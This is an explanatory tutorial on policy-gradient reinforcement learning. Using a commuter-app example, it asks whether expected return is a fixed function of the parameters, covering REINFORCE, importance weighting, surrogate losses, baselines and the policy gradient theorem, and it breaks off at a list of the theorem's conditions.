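# Whether the policy-gradient objective is a fixed function over parameter space

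## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards for the results, and changes its behavior to get more reward. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning techniques that adjust the program's internal numbers in small steps, each meant to raise the average reward. Developers use them to train robot controllers, game players and large language models.

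Policy-gradient methods differ from most of machine learning in where their training data come from. A program that learns to label photographs trains on a fixed collection, but a policy-gradient learner produces its own data by acting, so every change to the program also changes the data for the next step. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the objective from an ordinary supervised loss on this ground. The question is whether the learner is still maximizing one fixed function, or whether that function changes as it learns.

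### A commuter's app

Suppose a phone app decides each morning how its owner travels to work. The bus takes 30 minutes in any weather. The bicycle takes 20 minutes on a dry morning and 40 on a wet one, and 30% of mornings are wet. The app has no weather forecast. It holds a single adjustable number, θ, and picks the bicycle with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

At θ = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and a larger θ makes the bicycle more likely without ever making it certain.

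The number θ is the app's parameter. In a large neural network, θ stands for the whole list of billions of parameters. Parameter space is the set of all values θ can take. θ determines the policy, π_θ, which is a rule that gives every available action a probability in each state (each situation the program can face). An episode is a stretch of activity with a beginning and an end, here one morning's trip, and the return is the total reward over the episode. If the reward is minus the minutes traveled, the return is −20, −30 or −40.

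The expected return, J(θ), is the average return that the policy with parameters θ would earn, counting every episode that could happen in proportion to its probability. The bicycle averages 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 minutes, so

J(θ) = −26p − 30(1 − p) = −30 + 4p.

Gradient ascent on J means finding its slope at the current θ, taking a small step uphill, and repeating. The slope here is 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 at θ = 0 and is positive everywhere, so ascent moves the app toward the bicycle.

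That arithmetic used the journey times and the frequency of rain. The app has neither, so it has to estimate the slope from trips. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) does the same for robots, using a batch of N episodes. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), makes estimation part of its definition of policy-gradient methods. Its chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* gives an update that adds to θ a small multiple of a "stochastic estimate whose expectation approximates the gradient".

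Two quantities are packed into that phrase. A sampled estimate is the update direction that a program computes from one finite batch of episodes. The expected update is the average of the sampled estimate over all the batches that could have come up at the current θ. REINFORCE, one of the earliest policy-gradient algorithms, multiplies the return by a number that measures how raising θ would change the probability of the action taken (a short piece of calculus, the log-derivative trick, justifies the recipe). At θ = 0 that number is +½ for the bicycle and −½ for the bus, which gives these possible mornings:

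| Morning | Probability | Return | Sampled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, dry | 0.35 | −20 | −10 |
| Bicycle, wet | 0.15 | −40 | −20 |
| Bus | 0.50 | −30 | +15 |

The estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average −3.5 − 3 + 7.5 = 1, which is the slope of J. But no single morning yields an estimate close to 1, and the best morning, a dry ride, yields one with the wrong sign. With a step size of 0.1, that one ride would take θ from 0 to −1, cut the probability of cycling from 50% to 27%, and lower J from −28 to about −28.9. Larger batches reduce the error slowly, and even an average over 200 mornings has a typical error about as large as the slope.

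### What has to stay fixed

A fixed function, in the sense that matters here, is one whose value at θ does not depend on when training reaches θ, by what path, or who collected the data. To see what this requires of J, it helps to write J out for longer episodes. Let τ be a complete episode, a sequence of states s and actions a, and let R(τ) be its return. Following the course slides in Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), the probability of τ is a product,

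P(τ; θ) = p(s₁) · π_θ(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π_θ(a₂|s₂) · …

and J(θ) is the sum of P(τ; θ) · R(τ) over all possible episodes. The blog post *The likelihood-ratio gradient* sorts the factors of such a product into policy factors, which the designer controls through θ, and environment factors, which the designer typically does not know. For J to be a fixed function, three things outside the policy must stay the same: the environment's rule for what follows each action, the reward rule, and the distribution of starting states. The formula then has no slot for a date or a training history.

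Any of the three can fail for the commuter. The city might close the cycle path, or the owner might start to value exercise as well as speed. The rainy season might also raise the share of wet mornings from 30% to 60%. The bicycle would then average 32 minutes, J would become −30 − 2p, and the slope would reverse, so an app that had spent the summer learning to choose the bicycle would now favor the slower option. "J is fixed" therefore always means that J is fixed for a particular environment, reward rule and mix of starting states.

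An environment can react to what the learner does and still be fixed, as long as the rule by which it responds doesn't change. That rule can be random. A chess opponent that answers every position by the same rule is a fixed environment, even though different moves lead to very different games. A less obvious problem is that one episode can affect the start of the next. If the owner cycles to work and takes the bus home in the rain, the bicycle is at the office the next morning, so that day's starting state depends on the previous day's choice. It is then a mistake to treat each morning as a separate episode with an unchanging starting distribution.

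Nor does J have to ignore the policy's effect on its own data in order to be fixed. Sutton and Barto plot J for a corridor of three squares leading to a goal, where every step costs 1 and the middle square swaps the effects of left and right. The learner cannot tell the squares apart, so its policy comes down to one number, the probability p of choosing right. Solving for the average number of steps gives

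J = −(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)),

which peaks at about −11.6 near p = 0.59 and falls to about −44 at p = 0.95 and −82 at p = 0.05. A different p means different amounts of time in each square, and therefore different data. The curve has that effect in it already, because its height at each p is the return of a policy living with the data that this very p produces.

### Selection and control

People often describe training as selection, in which training picks a model that scores well from all the models in parameter space. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that the word "optimization" covers two different things, only one of which fits this description.

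His standard case of selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that repeatedly modifies a candidate solution and usually keeps the better version. It can construct any candidate in the space and get a score for it. No candidate's score depends on which ones came earlier, and only the final output matters. His standard case of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile flies one path and gets full feedback on that path alone. Each turn affects which turns are still possible, and the missile can't go back to try another. An observer who says that it hit a small target out of many possible outcomes has to supply the outcomes that never occurred.

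Demski found no clean criterion for separating selection from control. Perfect feedback does not separate them, because stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, works from noisy scores and he still counts it as selection, while a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller. Independence from earlier choices works better, but it misclassifies the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among slot machines whose odds never change. Demski calls that control because the gambler receives every win and loss along the way. The best criterion he found was whether a process is offline or online. An offline process can perform terribly along the way as long as the end product is good, whereas in an online process every outcome counts as it happens. His own counterexample is evolution, which he considers obviously selection even though it looks online. A commenter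 replied that evolution fails most of the checklist for selection, partly because earlier organisms make up the environment of later ones. By the end of the post, Demski was considering the idea that the distinction is more between kinds of analysis than between kinds of process.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Demski observed that its original motivation was online, but that practitioners mostly use it offline, "to produce effective agents, rather than as an effective agent". Another commenter classed it as control without qualification. Some of this disagreement probably comes from mixing two levels. Within an episode, the options are actions, and a policy that chooses among them to steer a robot is a controller by nearly all of Demski's criteria. Over a training run, the options are settings of θ, and it is much less clear whether the run resembles the annealing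 algorithm or the missile.

Demski turned to learning later that year in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). He uses "credit assignment" to mean turning feedback into improvements in strategy. This is hard because a learner might take the critical action at time 12 and see the reward only at time 32. Offline, the problem can be solved by brute force, by running one fixed design, adding up its rewards, and then doing the same with another design. Demski wrote that in this setting "you have a function you can optimize", but that in online learning you don't. He connected this claim directly to the earlier post, because a control process has no evaluation function to consult.

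Policy gradients looked like a possible exception, and he gives two reasons why they work. First, the learner does not need to know which action earned a reward, because it can credit every action that came before and good actions will come out ahead on average. Second, it does not need to know whether a reward was relatively high or low. In his illustration, a company that earned 100K this quarter gives its chief executive some fraction of it without deciding whether the executive deserved a bonus. Many individual updates are therefore in the wrong direction, as the dry ride's is in the table above, but the errors cancel on average, so the learner follows the gradient only in expectation and never calculates it.

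Demski thought that the errors cancel only if the learner gets into the same situation over and over. Practitioners arrange this with episodes and simulators they can restart at will, which he called "100% cheating" as an explanation of intelligence in the wild. He suspected that without those aids the method needs ergodicity, roughly the assumption that the environment keeps returning to the same states whatever the learner did long ago.

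A commenter challenged Demski with REINFORCE, which seems to learn to act directly from reward. Demski first replied that it depends on episode boundaries, quoting Sutton and Barto's remark that it is well defined only for the episodic case. The commenter then proposed a version without episodes, in which older actions get less credit. Demski eventually called this a plausible counterexample to the "gradient gap", his term for the lack of any direct signal for how to improve when learning to act, though he kept his reservation about ergodicity. His claim therefore applies most clearly to a learner with one unrepeatable life, and it leaves open how to classify a training run with restarts and millions of episodes.

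### Three questions that need separate answers

The Stanford slides show how much the data can shift during such a run. A simulated humanoid earns reward for forward speed. In one batch it mostly falls over or stands still, and the update favors falling forward. In a better batch it also stumbles, walks and runs, and falling forward now earns less than the average. An on-policy method updates a policy only on data from that same policy, so it has to collect a new batch after every update.

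J does not change during training. A steady walking gait has the same expected return before training begins as it does once training finds it. The data do change, however, and each batch depends on all the earlier ones through the policy they produced. This makes training look much more like steering than like comparing candidates.

Both intuitions can be right, because "training climbs J" runs several claims together. For any particular training set-up it is worth asking:

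1. Is there a function of θ alone, fixed in the sense defined above?
2. Is the expected update the gradient of that function?
3. Does a run with finite samples behave like ascent on it?

The answers can differ, because J can exist even when the expected update does not follow its gradient. Suppose the commuter's app loses its record of every wet morning in the rainy season. J exists and its slope at θ = 0 is −0.5, so the app should move toward the bus. But only dry mornings contribute to the expected update, which is +1, so the app will drift toward the slower choice. More data will not help, since the average update itself has the wrong sign.

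The original app has the opposite problem. Its expected update is correct, but one unlucky step can still leave it cycling less and so gathering less evidence about cycling. Sutton and Barto report that REINFORCE converges to a local optimum under standard conditions with shrinking step sizes, but that result describes the long run, and actual training runs are finite. The familiar objection that training never updates on what did not happen could be about the expected update or about a finite run, and each version needs a different reply.

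Answering yes to all three questions about J would not show that training is selection. Gradient ascent takes a short step based on the slope at the current point, without comparing the current model with a distant one. On a landscape with several peaks, its end point can depend on where it started. Demski was willing to count local search as selection because every option stays available and only the algorithm restricts the search to nearby ones. Someone who thinks selection requires comparing the candidates could answer yes to all three questions and still not call training selection.

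## One choice between two actions: the log-derivative trick

The simplest case is a single choice with no weather. Suppose the reward is 1 when the commuter's app picks the bicycle and 0 when it picks the bus. The app still picks the bicycle with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), which is the logistic function, usually written σ(θ). The expected return is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), so J(θ) = σ(θ). This S-shaped curve has height 0.5 at θ = 0 and 0.881 at θ = 2. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0 and 0.105 at θ = 2.

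The log-derivative trick lets us estimate those slopes from a record of actions and rewards, without knowing the formula for J.

### From a slope to an average

Let π_θ(a) be the probability of action a, R(a) its reward, and ∇ the slope with respect to θ (with many parameters, the list of slopes, one for each). Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, give the derivation for any random outcome. For a choice among actions it reads:

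J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) · R(a)

∇J(θ) = Σ R(a) · ∇π_θ(a)

∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) · R(a) · ∇π_θ(a) / π_θ(a)

∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) · R(a) · ∇log π_θ(a)

The rewards do not depend on θ, so differentiating J changes only the probabilities, and each reward is now weighted by ∇π_θ(a). A learner cannot sample actions using these weights because they are not probabilities. At θ = 0 they are +0.25 for the bicycle and −0.25 for the bus, and a probability cannot be negative. Multiplying and dividing each term by π_θ(a) leaves the sum unchanged and makes π_θ(a) the weight again, multiplied by the ratio ∇π_θ(a) / π_θ(a). This ratio is the derivative of a logarithm, ∇log π_θ(a), so ∇π_θ(a) = π_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a).

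The sum is now an average over actions that the policy takes, so the learner can estimate it by acting, multiplying each reward by ∇log π for the action taken, and averaging the products. The factor ∇log π is the rate at which an action's probability changes with θ, divided by that probability. For the app, it is 1 − p for the bicycle and −p for the bus. At θ = 0 these are +½ and −½, the values used earlier for the commuter's mornings.

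| | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that are the bicycle | 0.5 | 0.881 |
| R · ∇log π for each bicycle choice | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| R · ∇log π for each bus choice | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all choices | 0.25 | 0.105 |

Both averages match the slopes from the formula. Out of 1,000 choices, about 500 are the bicycle at θ = 0 and about 881 at θ = 2. Each bicycle choice also adds less to the average at θ = 2, where its probability has little room left to grow. J is the same curve σ(θ) at both points. The distribution of the samples has changed, which someone who saw only the two batches might mistake for a change in the target of training.

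*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, the learning rule that uses this average, for neural networks with random outputs. After each trial, REINFORCE changes every weight by a step size times the reward (less an optional baseline) times the slope of the log-probability. Williams proved that when all weights share a step size, the average change equals that step size times the gradient of expected reward. For a logistic unit, his multiplier is y − p, where y is the unit's output, 1 or 0. The app uses this rule.

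Williams also required the environment to stay fixed, and on that condition he called expected reward "a well-defined, deterministic function" of the weights. He described the learner's objective as searching the space of all possible weights for the best point, wording that suggests selecting among settings of the weights. However, his algorithm never compares two settings.

The trick is older than REINFORCE. Baxter and Bartlett trace it to work on simulation in the late 1960s and treat Williams's version as an independent development. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) also mentions a 1967 application to the design of stable nuclear reactors. Researchers who studied queues later called it the likelihood-ratio method. The trick was attractive because it gets every slope from the same set of samples. The obvious alternative, nudging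 each parameter in turn and rerunning the simulation, is impractical with many parameters.

### Using data that another policy collected

If J is a fixed function, its slope at θ = 2 should not depend on which app collected the data. Suppose the app at θ = 2 has no records, but we have a long log from a second app that chooses by tossing a fair coin. The bicycle is half the choices in that log, but would be 88.1% of the choices in the first app's own log.

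Importance weighting corrects for the difference. It multiplies each record by the probability of the action under the policy of interest, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The weight is 0.881 / 0.5 = 1.762 for a bicycle choice and 0.119 / 0.5 = 0.238 for a bus choice. The reweighted average of R · ∇log π, with ∇log π taken at θ = 2, is

0.5 × 1.762 × 1 × 0.119 + 0.5 × 0.238 × 0 × (−0.881) = 0.105,

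which is the slope of J at θ = 2. The same log also gives the height of J there, since 0.5 × 1.762 × 1 = 0.881. It works in the other direction too: records from θ = 2, suitably reweighted, give the slope of 0.25 at θ = 0. The probabilities of the collecting policy cancel, and what remains depends only on the θ in question.

The precision of the estimate does depend on which app collected the data. One reweighted record from the coin-tossing app has a standard deviation about 2.7 times that of one choice made at θ = 2, so that app's log has to be about seven times as long to be equally accurate. If the coin-tossing app had never chosen the bicycle, its log would contain no bicycle records to reweight, and we could not recover J at θ = 2 from it, even though J would still exist.

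Mohamed and colleagues show that the log-derivative trick is importance weighting in the limit of a very small change in θ. For example, records from θ = 0 can be used to estimate the average reward at θ = 0.1, where the probability of cycling is 0.525. The weights are 1.05 for the bicycle and 0.95 for the bus, and the reweighted average reward is 0.525. Subtracting J(0) = 0.5 and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.25 to two decimal places. As the change in θ shrinks toward zero, this quotient approaches the average of R · ∇log π.

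Training never tries the neighboring models, but it doesn't need to in order to find the slope. A policy at θ = 0.1 takes the same two actions as one at θ = 0, in slightly different proportions, so the rewards recorded for those actions are enough to calculate the neighboring policy's expected reward.

The argument fails when a policy at a nearby θ can take an action that the current policy cannot. Mohamed and colleagues give a standard example, which amounts to a learner that picks a number uniformly between 0 and θ and earns that number as its reward. Its expected return is θ/2, which has a slope of +½, but the log-derivative formula gives −½. Raising θ makes every number now in range slightly less likely and brings larger numbers into range. The formula includes only the first effect, because no current sample lies beyond θ. J is still a fixed function here, but the expected update points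 the wrong way. This failure cannot occur in the app, because the logistic function gives both actions a positive probability at every θ.

### Where θ enters in supervised learning

Suppose that instead of earning rewards, the app learned to imitate its owner from a file of ten past mornings, seven by bicycle and three by bus. The standard supervised method maximizes the average log-probability of the recorded choices,

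0.7 · log p + 0.3 · log(1 − p).

Its slope is 0.7 − p, so the app would settle on cycling 70% of the time. The file stays the same, and θ changes only the score that each record gets.

With rewards, by contrast, the score for each action is constant, 1 for the bicycle and 0 for the bus, and θ changes how often each action occurs. Mohamed and colleagues write both cases as the average of a function f over a probability distribution. They call parameters inside f structural and parameters inside the distribution distributional. In both cases, the average depends only on θ. It is a fixed function if the rule for getting from θ to a value is fixed, even without data stored in a file as in supervised learning.

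The formulas for the two updates are also nearly the same. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that reinforcement learning on language models mostly looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs. A supervised step on a recorded bicycle choice moves θ along ∇log π for the bicycle. When the app itself chooses the bicycle, a REINFORCE step moves θ along the same gradient multiplied by the reward.

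θ can also enter in both places, for example if the designer adds a bonus for keeping the app's choices varied and computes the bonus from the policy's probabilities. The expected return is still a function of θ. Its slope then has a second term, which Baxter and Bartlett include in their general formula: the average slope of the reward itself.

### The loss in the code

Much of the confusion about whether the objective changes comes from how programmers implement the update. They usually use automatic differentiation, software that computes the slopes of whatever formula it is given. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains that these implementations construct an objective whose gradient is the policy-gradient estimate. For the app, this objective is the average of R · log π_θ over a batch of recorded choices. The formula treats the batch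 as constant, so it doesn't account for the fact that a different θ would have produced a different batch.

Take a large batch from θ = 0, in which half the choices are the bicycle. The frozen-sample loss (a "loss" by habit, although here the program climbs it) is

L₀(θ) = 0.5 · log σ(θ), with slope 0.5 · (1 − σ(θ)).

At θ = 0 the slope of L₀ is 0.25, the same as the slope of J. At θ = 2 the slope of L₀ is 0.060, but the slope of J is 0.105. They differ because L₀ still weights the bicycle at 0.5, its share of choices at θ = 0, while a policy at θ = 2 takes it 88.1% of the time. If the program collects a new batch at θ = 2, it builds a new loss, L₂(θ) = 0.881 · log σ(θ), whose slope at θ = 2 is the correct 0.105.

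| | Value at θ = 0 | Slope at θ = 0 | Value at θ = 2 | Slope at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| L₀, samples from θ = 0 | −0.347 | 0.25 | −0.063 | 0.060 |
| L₂, samples from θ = 2 | −0.611 | 0.440 | −0.112 | 0.105 |

Each loss has the same slope as J at the point where the app collected the samples, but at no other point in the table, and its value does not match J's anywhere. At θ = 2, the loss drops from −0.063 to −0.112 when the new batch replaces the old one, although the policy and its expected return have not changed. The claim that "the objective changes at every step" is therefore true of the loss in the code but not of J.

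With slightly different rewards, the slope of the old loss can even have the wrong sign. If the bus earns 0.5 instead of 0, the bicycle is still better, and J = 0.5 + 0.5p increases everywhere. But the frozen-sample loss from θ = 0 becomes 0.5 · log p + 0.25 · log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 2/3. At θ = 2 its slope is −0.161, while the slope of J is +0.052. A program that kept maximizing this loss would stop at cycling two mornings in three, however many samples it had. Without importance weights, the gradient estimate is guaranteed to be right on average only when the current policy collects the batch.

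Even at the point of collection, L₀ matches only the slope of J. With the original rewards, J has no curvature at θ = 0, where the S-curve switches from bending upward to bending downward, but L₀ has a second derivative of −0.125 there. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, studied this failure for a general class of surrogate losses. In their worked example, the true second derivative is −4, but applying the surrogate recipe twice gives −2. They trace the error to treating part of the objective as a fixed sample, which removes its dependence on the parameters. They propose a different expression that keeps this dependence and gives correct derivatives of every order. Methods that rely on curvature need this correction, but plain gradient ascent doesn't because it uses only the first derivative.

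Ratio-based surrogate objectives, which use the importance weight in place of the logarithm, behave differently away from the point of collection.

### Subtracting a baseline

Most implementations subtract a baseline b from the reward before multiplying by ∇log π. This changes every individual estimate. The expected update stays the same, because the subtracted part averages to zero:

Σ π_θ(a) · b · ∇log π_θ(a) = b · Σ ∇π_θ(a) = b · ∇ Σ π_θ(a) = b · ∇1 = 0.

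The action probabilities add up to 1 at every θ, so the slope of their sum is zero. When θ rises, the probability of choosing the bicycle increases by exactly as much as the probability of choosing the bus decreases. A reward that both actions share therefore adds nothing to the slope of the expected reward.

With a baseline of b = 0.5 at θ = 2, each bicycle choice contributes 0.5 × 0.119 = 0.060, and each bus choice contributes (−0.5) × (−0.881) = 0.440. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.881 and 0.119, these contributions average 0.105, as before. The bus choices contributed nothing without the baseline, but now account for half of this average.

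Subtracting a baseline can change single estimates a lot. The original app, with rewards in minus minutes, moved away from the bicycle after a quick, dry ride because the reward, −20, was negative. Its average return at θ = 0 was −28. Using that as the baseline changes the three sampled estimates from −10, −20 and +15 to +4, −6 and +1. Their weighted average is still 1, but the estimate from the dry ride is now positive, as it should be. A good baseline makes the estimates less noisy, which can change how a run turns out.

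The proof moves b outside the sum, which is valid only if b does not depend on the action just sampled. Williams states the same condition. In the extreme case, a program subtracts the batch average from a batch of one, so the reward just received is its own baseline and every update is zero, whatever the slope of J.

A baseline may depend on earlier trials, however, and Williams discusses a running average of past rewards. As the policy improves, that average rises, and a result that once counted as good begins to count as bad, as falling forward did in the humanoid example from the Stanford slides. The objective stays the same, because the algebra above holds for any b. If the baseline rises between steps, the expected update is still the gradient of the same J.

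What a baseline does change is the frozen-sample loss away from the point of collection. With rewards of 1 and 0, samples from θ = 0 and b = 0.5, the loss becomes

0.25 · log p − 0.25 · log(1 − p) = 0.25 · θ,

a straight line. Its slope is 0.25 everywhere, while the slope of J falls to 0.105 at θ = 2 and 0.007 at θ = 5. A program that kept climbing this line without collecting new data would push θ up forever. That does little harm when the bicycle really is better, but after an unlucky batch the line can slope toward the worse action and never level off. Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated steps on this kind of loss with the same data are "not well-justified" and often lead to destructively large updates. In their tests on seven simulated robot tasks, it did no better than an unconstrained ratio-based variant that averaged −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best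 result 1.

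## A two-step task: the policy gradient theorem when actions decide which states are seen

With a single choice, the app influenced how often each action appeared in its records, but the decision was the same every time. In a longer task, an early action also determines which decisions come later. This applies to everything a language model writes. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, so each token becomes part of the next state.

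This makes it harder to see how J could have a usable gradient. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it is not obvious how expected return depends on θ, because changing the policy also changes the distribution of states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a naive derivative would seem to need the slope of the visit frequencies (how often the policy reaches each state), and therefore the environment's unknown transition probabilities. An update that left out this slope might ignore part of the learner's effect on its own data, in which case it would not be the gradient of J.

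A small task from Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, is enough to settle the matter. They built it to study discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, but here every reward counts in full. In the commuter's terms, the app now makes up to two choices. At the front door (state 1), action 1 is to cycle to the railway station, and action 2 is to take the bus, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. At the station (state 2), action 1 is to board the express, which pays 1, and action 2 is to board the slow train, which pays 0. Each choice has its own parameter. The app picks action 1 with probability p₁ = σ(θ₁) at the door and p₂ = σ(θ₂) at the station, so

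J(θ₁, θ₂) = σ(θ₁) · σ(θ₂).

J is now a surface over the (θ₁, θ₂) plane. At (0, 0), p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, so J is 0.25. Differentiating J gives slopes of p₁(1 − p₁)p₂ in θ₁ and p₁p₂(1 − p₂) in θ₂, so the gradient at (0, 0) is (0.125, 0.125). A learner without the formula has to estimate this gradient from experience, and there are two standard ways to show that it can.

### Adding up whole episodes

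The log-derivative trick works on a whole episode τ as if it were one large action. Since P(τ; θ) is a product of policy and environment factors, its logarithm is a sum:

log P(τ; θ) = log p(s₁) + log π_θ(a₁|s₁) + log p(s₂|s₁, a₁) + log π_θ(a₂|s₂) + …

The environment terms do not contain θ, so their slopes are zero. What remains is

∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) · R(τ) · [∇log π_θ(a₁|s₁) + ∇log π_θ(a₂|s₂) + …].

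In the commuter's task, only the episode of cycling and then boarding the express has a nonzero return. Its probability is p₁p₂ and its bracket is (1 − p₁, 1 − p₂). At (0, 0), their product is 0.25 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.125, 0.125), as expected.

Suppose one ride in five ends in a puncture and a reward of 0. The rewarded episode then has probability 0.8p₁p₂, and the gradient at (0, 0) falls to (0.1, 0.1). The bracket stays the same because log 0.8 is a constant. The app doesn't need to estimate the puncture rate because punctures already reduce the share of rewarded mornings in its records from 25% to 20%. Bista makes the general point that the transition probabilities strongly affect which episodes the learner samples, although their slope never enters the formula. If the puncture rate depended on θ, the log-probability of avoiding a puncture would also have a slope and the formula would omit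 it, which is the difficulty with environments that react to the policy.

The formula multiplies every action's term by the whole return, including rewards that arrived before the action. OpenAI's *Proof for Don't Let the Past Distract You* shows that those earlier rewards contribute nothing on average. If the app earned an extra 0.5 for reaching the station, it would already have that reward when choosing a train, so the 0.5 would act like a baseline and average out. Later rewards do not cancel this way. An app that caught the express must have cycled, so the factor for θ₁ in rewarded episodes is always 1 − p₁, and no negative factors offset it. Each action therefore needs credit only for the rewards that follow it. The average total of those rewards, given the state s and the action a, is the action value Q(s, a).

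### Working through the states one at a time

The second derivation starts from the state value V(s), the average return from state s onward. In the commuter's task V(2) = p₂ and V(1) = p₁p₂ = J. In general,

V(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s) · Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) · V(s′),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The product rule then gives

∇V(s) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) · Q(s, a) + Σ_a π_θ(a|s) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) · ∇V(s′).

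The first sum is the effect of choosing differently in s, with the value of everything afterward held constant. The second contains the same unknown, ∇V, one step later, weighted by the chance of arriving there. We can substitute the formula into itself until the episode ends. For the commuter that takes two lines:

∇V(2) = ∇p₂ · 1

∇V(1) = ∇p₁ · V(2) + p₁ · ∇V(2) = ∇p₁ · p₂ + p₁ · ∇p₂.

The p₁ in the last term is the share of mornings on which the app reaches the station. In a larger task, the substitution leaves each state's term multiplied by d(s), the expected number of visits to s per episode:

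∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) · Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) · Q(s, a).

This is the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved in 1999 in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, both for returns from a fixed starting state and for long-run average reward per step. They credit Marbach and Tsitsiklis with first discussing the average-reward version, and add that Williams's theory of REINFORCE can also be read as implying the result. They stress that "the effect of policy changes on the distribution of states does not appear". The formula contains d(s), which a learner samples by acting, but not ∇d(s), which it could not sample that way.

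### Where the change in visits went

It is tempting to read the missing ∇d(s) as an approximation that treats the visit frequencies as constant, but the theorem is exact. We can see where the term went by writing J as visits to the station times the average reward per visit, J = d(2) · p₂. Then

∇J = ∇d(2) · p₂ + d(2) · ∇p₂,

and the slope of the visit frequency is in plain view. Since d(2) = p₁, the first term equals ∇p₁ · p₂. The theorem has the same term under state 1, as the change in the probability of cycling multiplied by the action value of cycling. Going to the station is valuable because of what the app can do there, so the action value at the door already includes the benefit of more visits.

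At (0, 0), the slope in θ₁ comes entirely from this term. Adding a separate correction for the change in visits would count that change twice and give 0.25 instead of 0.125. The opposite mistake is to credit each action only with its immediate reward. The app would then learn which train to board but get no signal to go to the station.

The visit frequencies do need separate treatment when the policy changes by more than an infinitesimal amount. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, use the performance difference lemma, which gives the exact gain from replacing an old policy with a new one. It adds up the old policy's advantages (how much better each action is than the old policy's average in that state) over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there.

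If both probabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.6, J rises from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11. The better choice at the door accounts for 0.05. The better choice at the station adds 0.1 per visit, and the new policy makes 0.6 visits per morning, which accounts for the other 0.06. With the old visit frequency of 0.5, the total would be only 0.10. The missing 0.01 is the change in visits (0.1) times the gain per visit (0.1).

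If the probabilities rise only to 0.51, the true gain is 0.0101 and the calculation with old visits gives 0.0100. A step one-tenth as large has an error one-hundredth as large. The slope describes the limit of ever smaller steps, where the ratio of this error to the gain goes to zero.

### Visit frequencies as part of the landscape

The table varies only the choice at the front door. It keeps θ₂ at 0, so the app is always equally likely to pick either train.

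| θ₁ | Mornings that reach the station | J | Slope in θ₁ | Slope in θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.0045 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.246 |

At θ₁ = −4 the app reaches the station about once in 56 mornings. It chooses trains as poorly as in the other rows, yet the slope in θ₂ is only about 0.0045, one twenty-eighth of its value at (0, 0). This slope is correct, because the app reaches the station so rarely that even a perfect choice of train would raise J only from 0.009 to 0.018.

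The surface stays the same throughout. If θ₁ returns to 0, the slope in θ₂ is 0.125 again, regardless of the path training took or how long θ₁ stayed at −4. Changing θ₁ affects how much the app learns about trains because it moves the app to a flatter or steeper part of the same surface.

The learner's influence on its data therefore goes beyond sampling noise, and it can be harmful even with a perfect gradient. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, followed gradient ascent in the limit of an infinitesimally small learning rate, in a world with two states, i and j. The initial policy spent 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. Learning in i made the policy stay there more, which reduced its visits to j and so slowed learning in j. The share of time in j fell as low as one in ten million, and the average reward reached an extremely flat plateau.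 An observer could reasonably say that the policy's early behavior had shut down later learning, but the policy was also climbing one fixed function throughout, and its path crossed a nearly flat region of that function.

Kakade and Langford regard this as a fault in the objective. They write that expected return is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states", even where the best policy depends on such an improvement. They propose starting episodes from a more even spread of states. If half of the app's episodes began at the station, the objective would be 0.5p₁p₂ + 0.5p₂, and its slope in θ₂ at (−4, 0) would be 0.127 instead of 0.0045. This new objective is a different fixed function, but it has the same best policy in this task. Kakade and Langford warn that when the parameters cannot represent every policy, the best available policy for the new function may do badly on the original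 one.

A small gradient is therefore weak evidence that training is near the maximum. For policies whose parameters are the action probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues show that the shortfall from the best policy is at most a measure of the remaining slope multiplied by a visit ratio. This ratio is how often the best policy visits a state divided by how often the current policy does, taken at the state where it is largest. At (−4, 0) it is about 56, because the best policy goes to the station every morning and the current policy goes about one morning in 56.

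### The conditions

The theorem depends on four conditions:

- The environment, rewards and starting states stay fixed, as J itself requires, and do not depend on θ.
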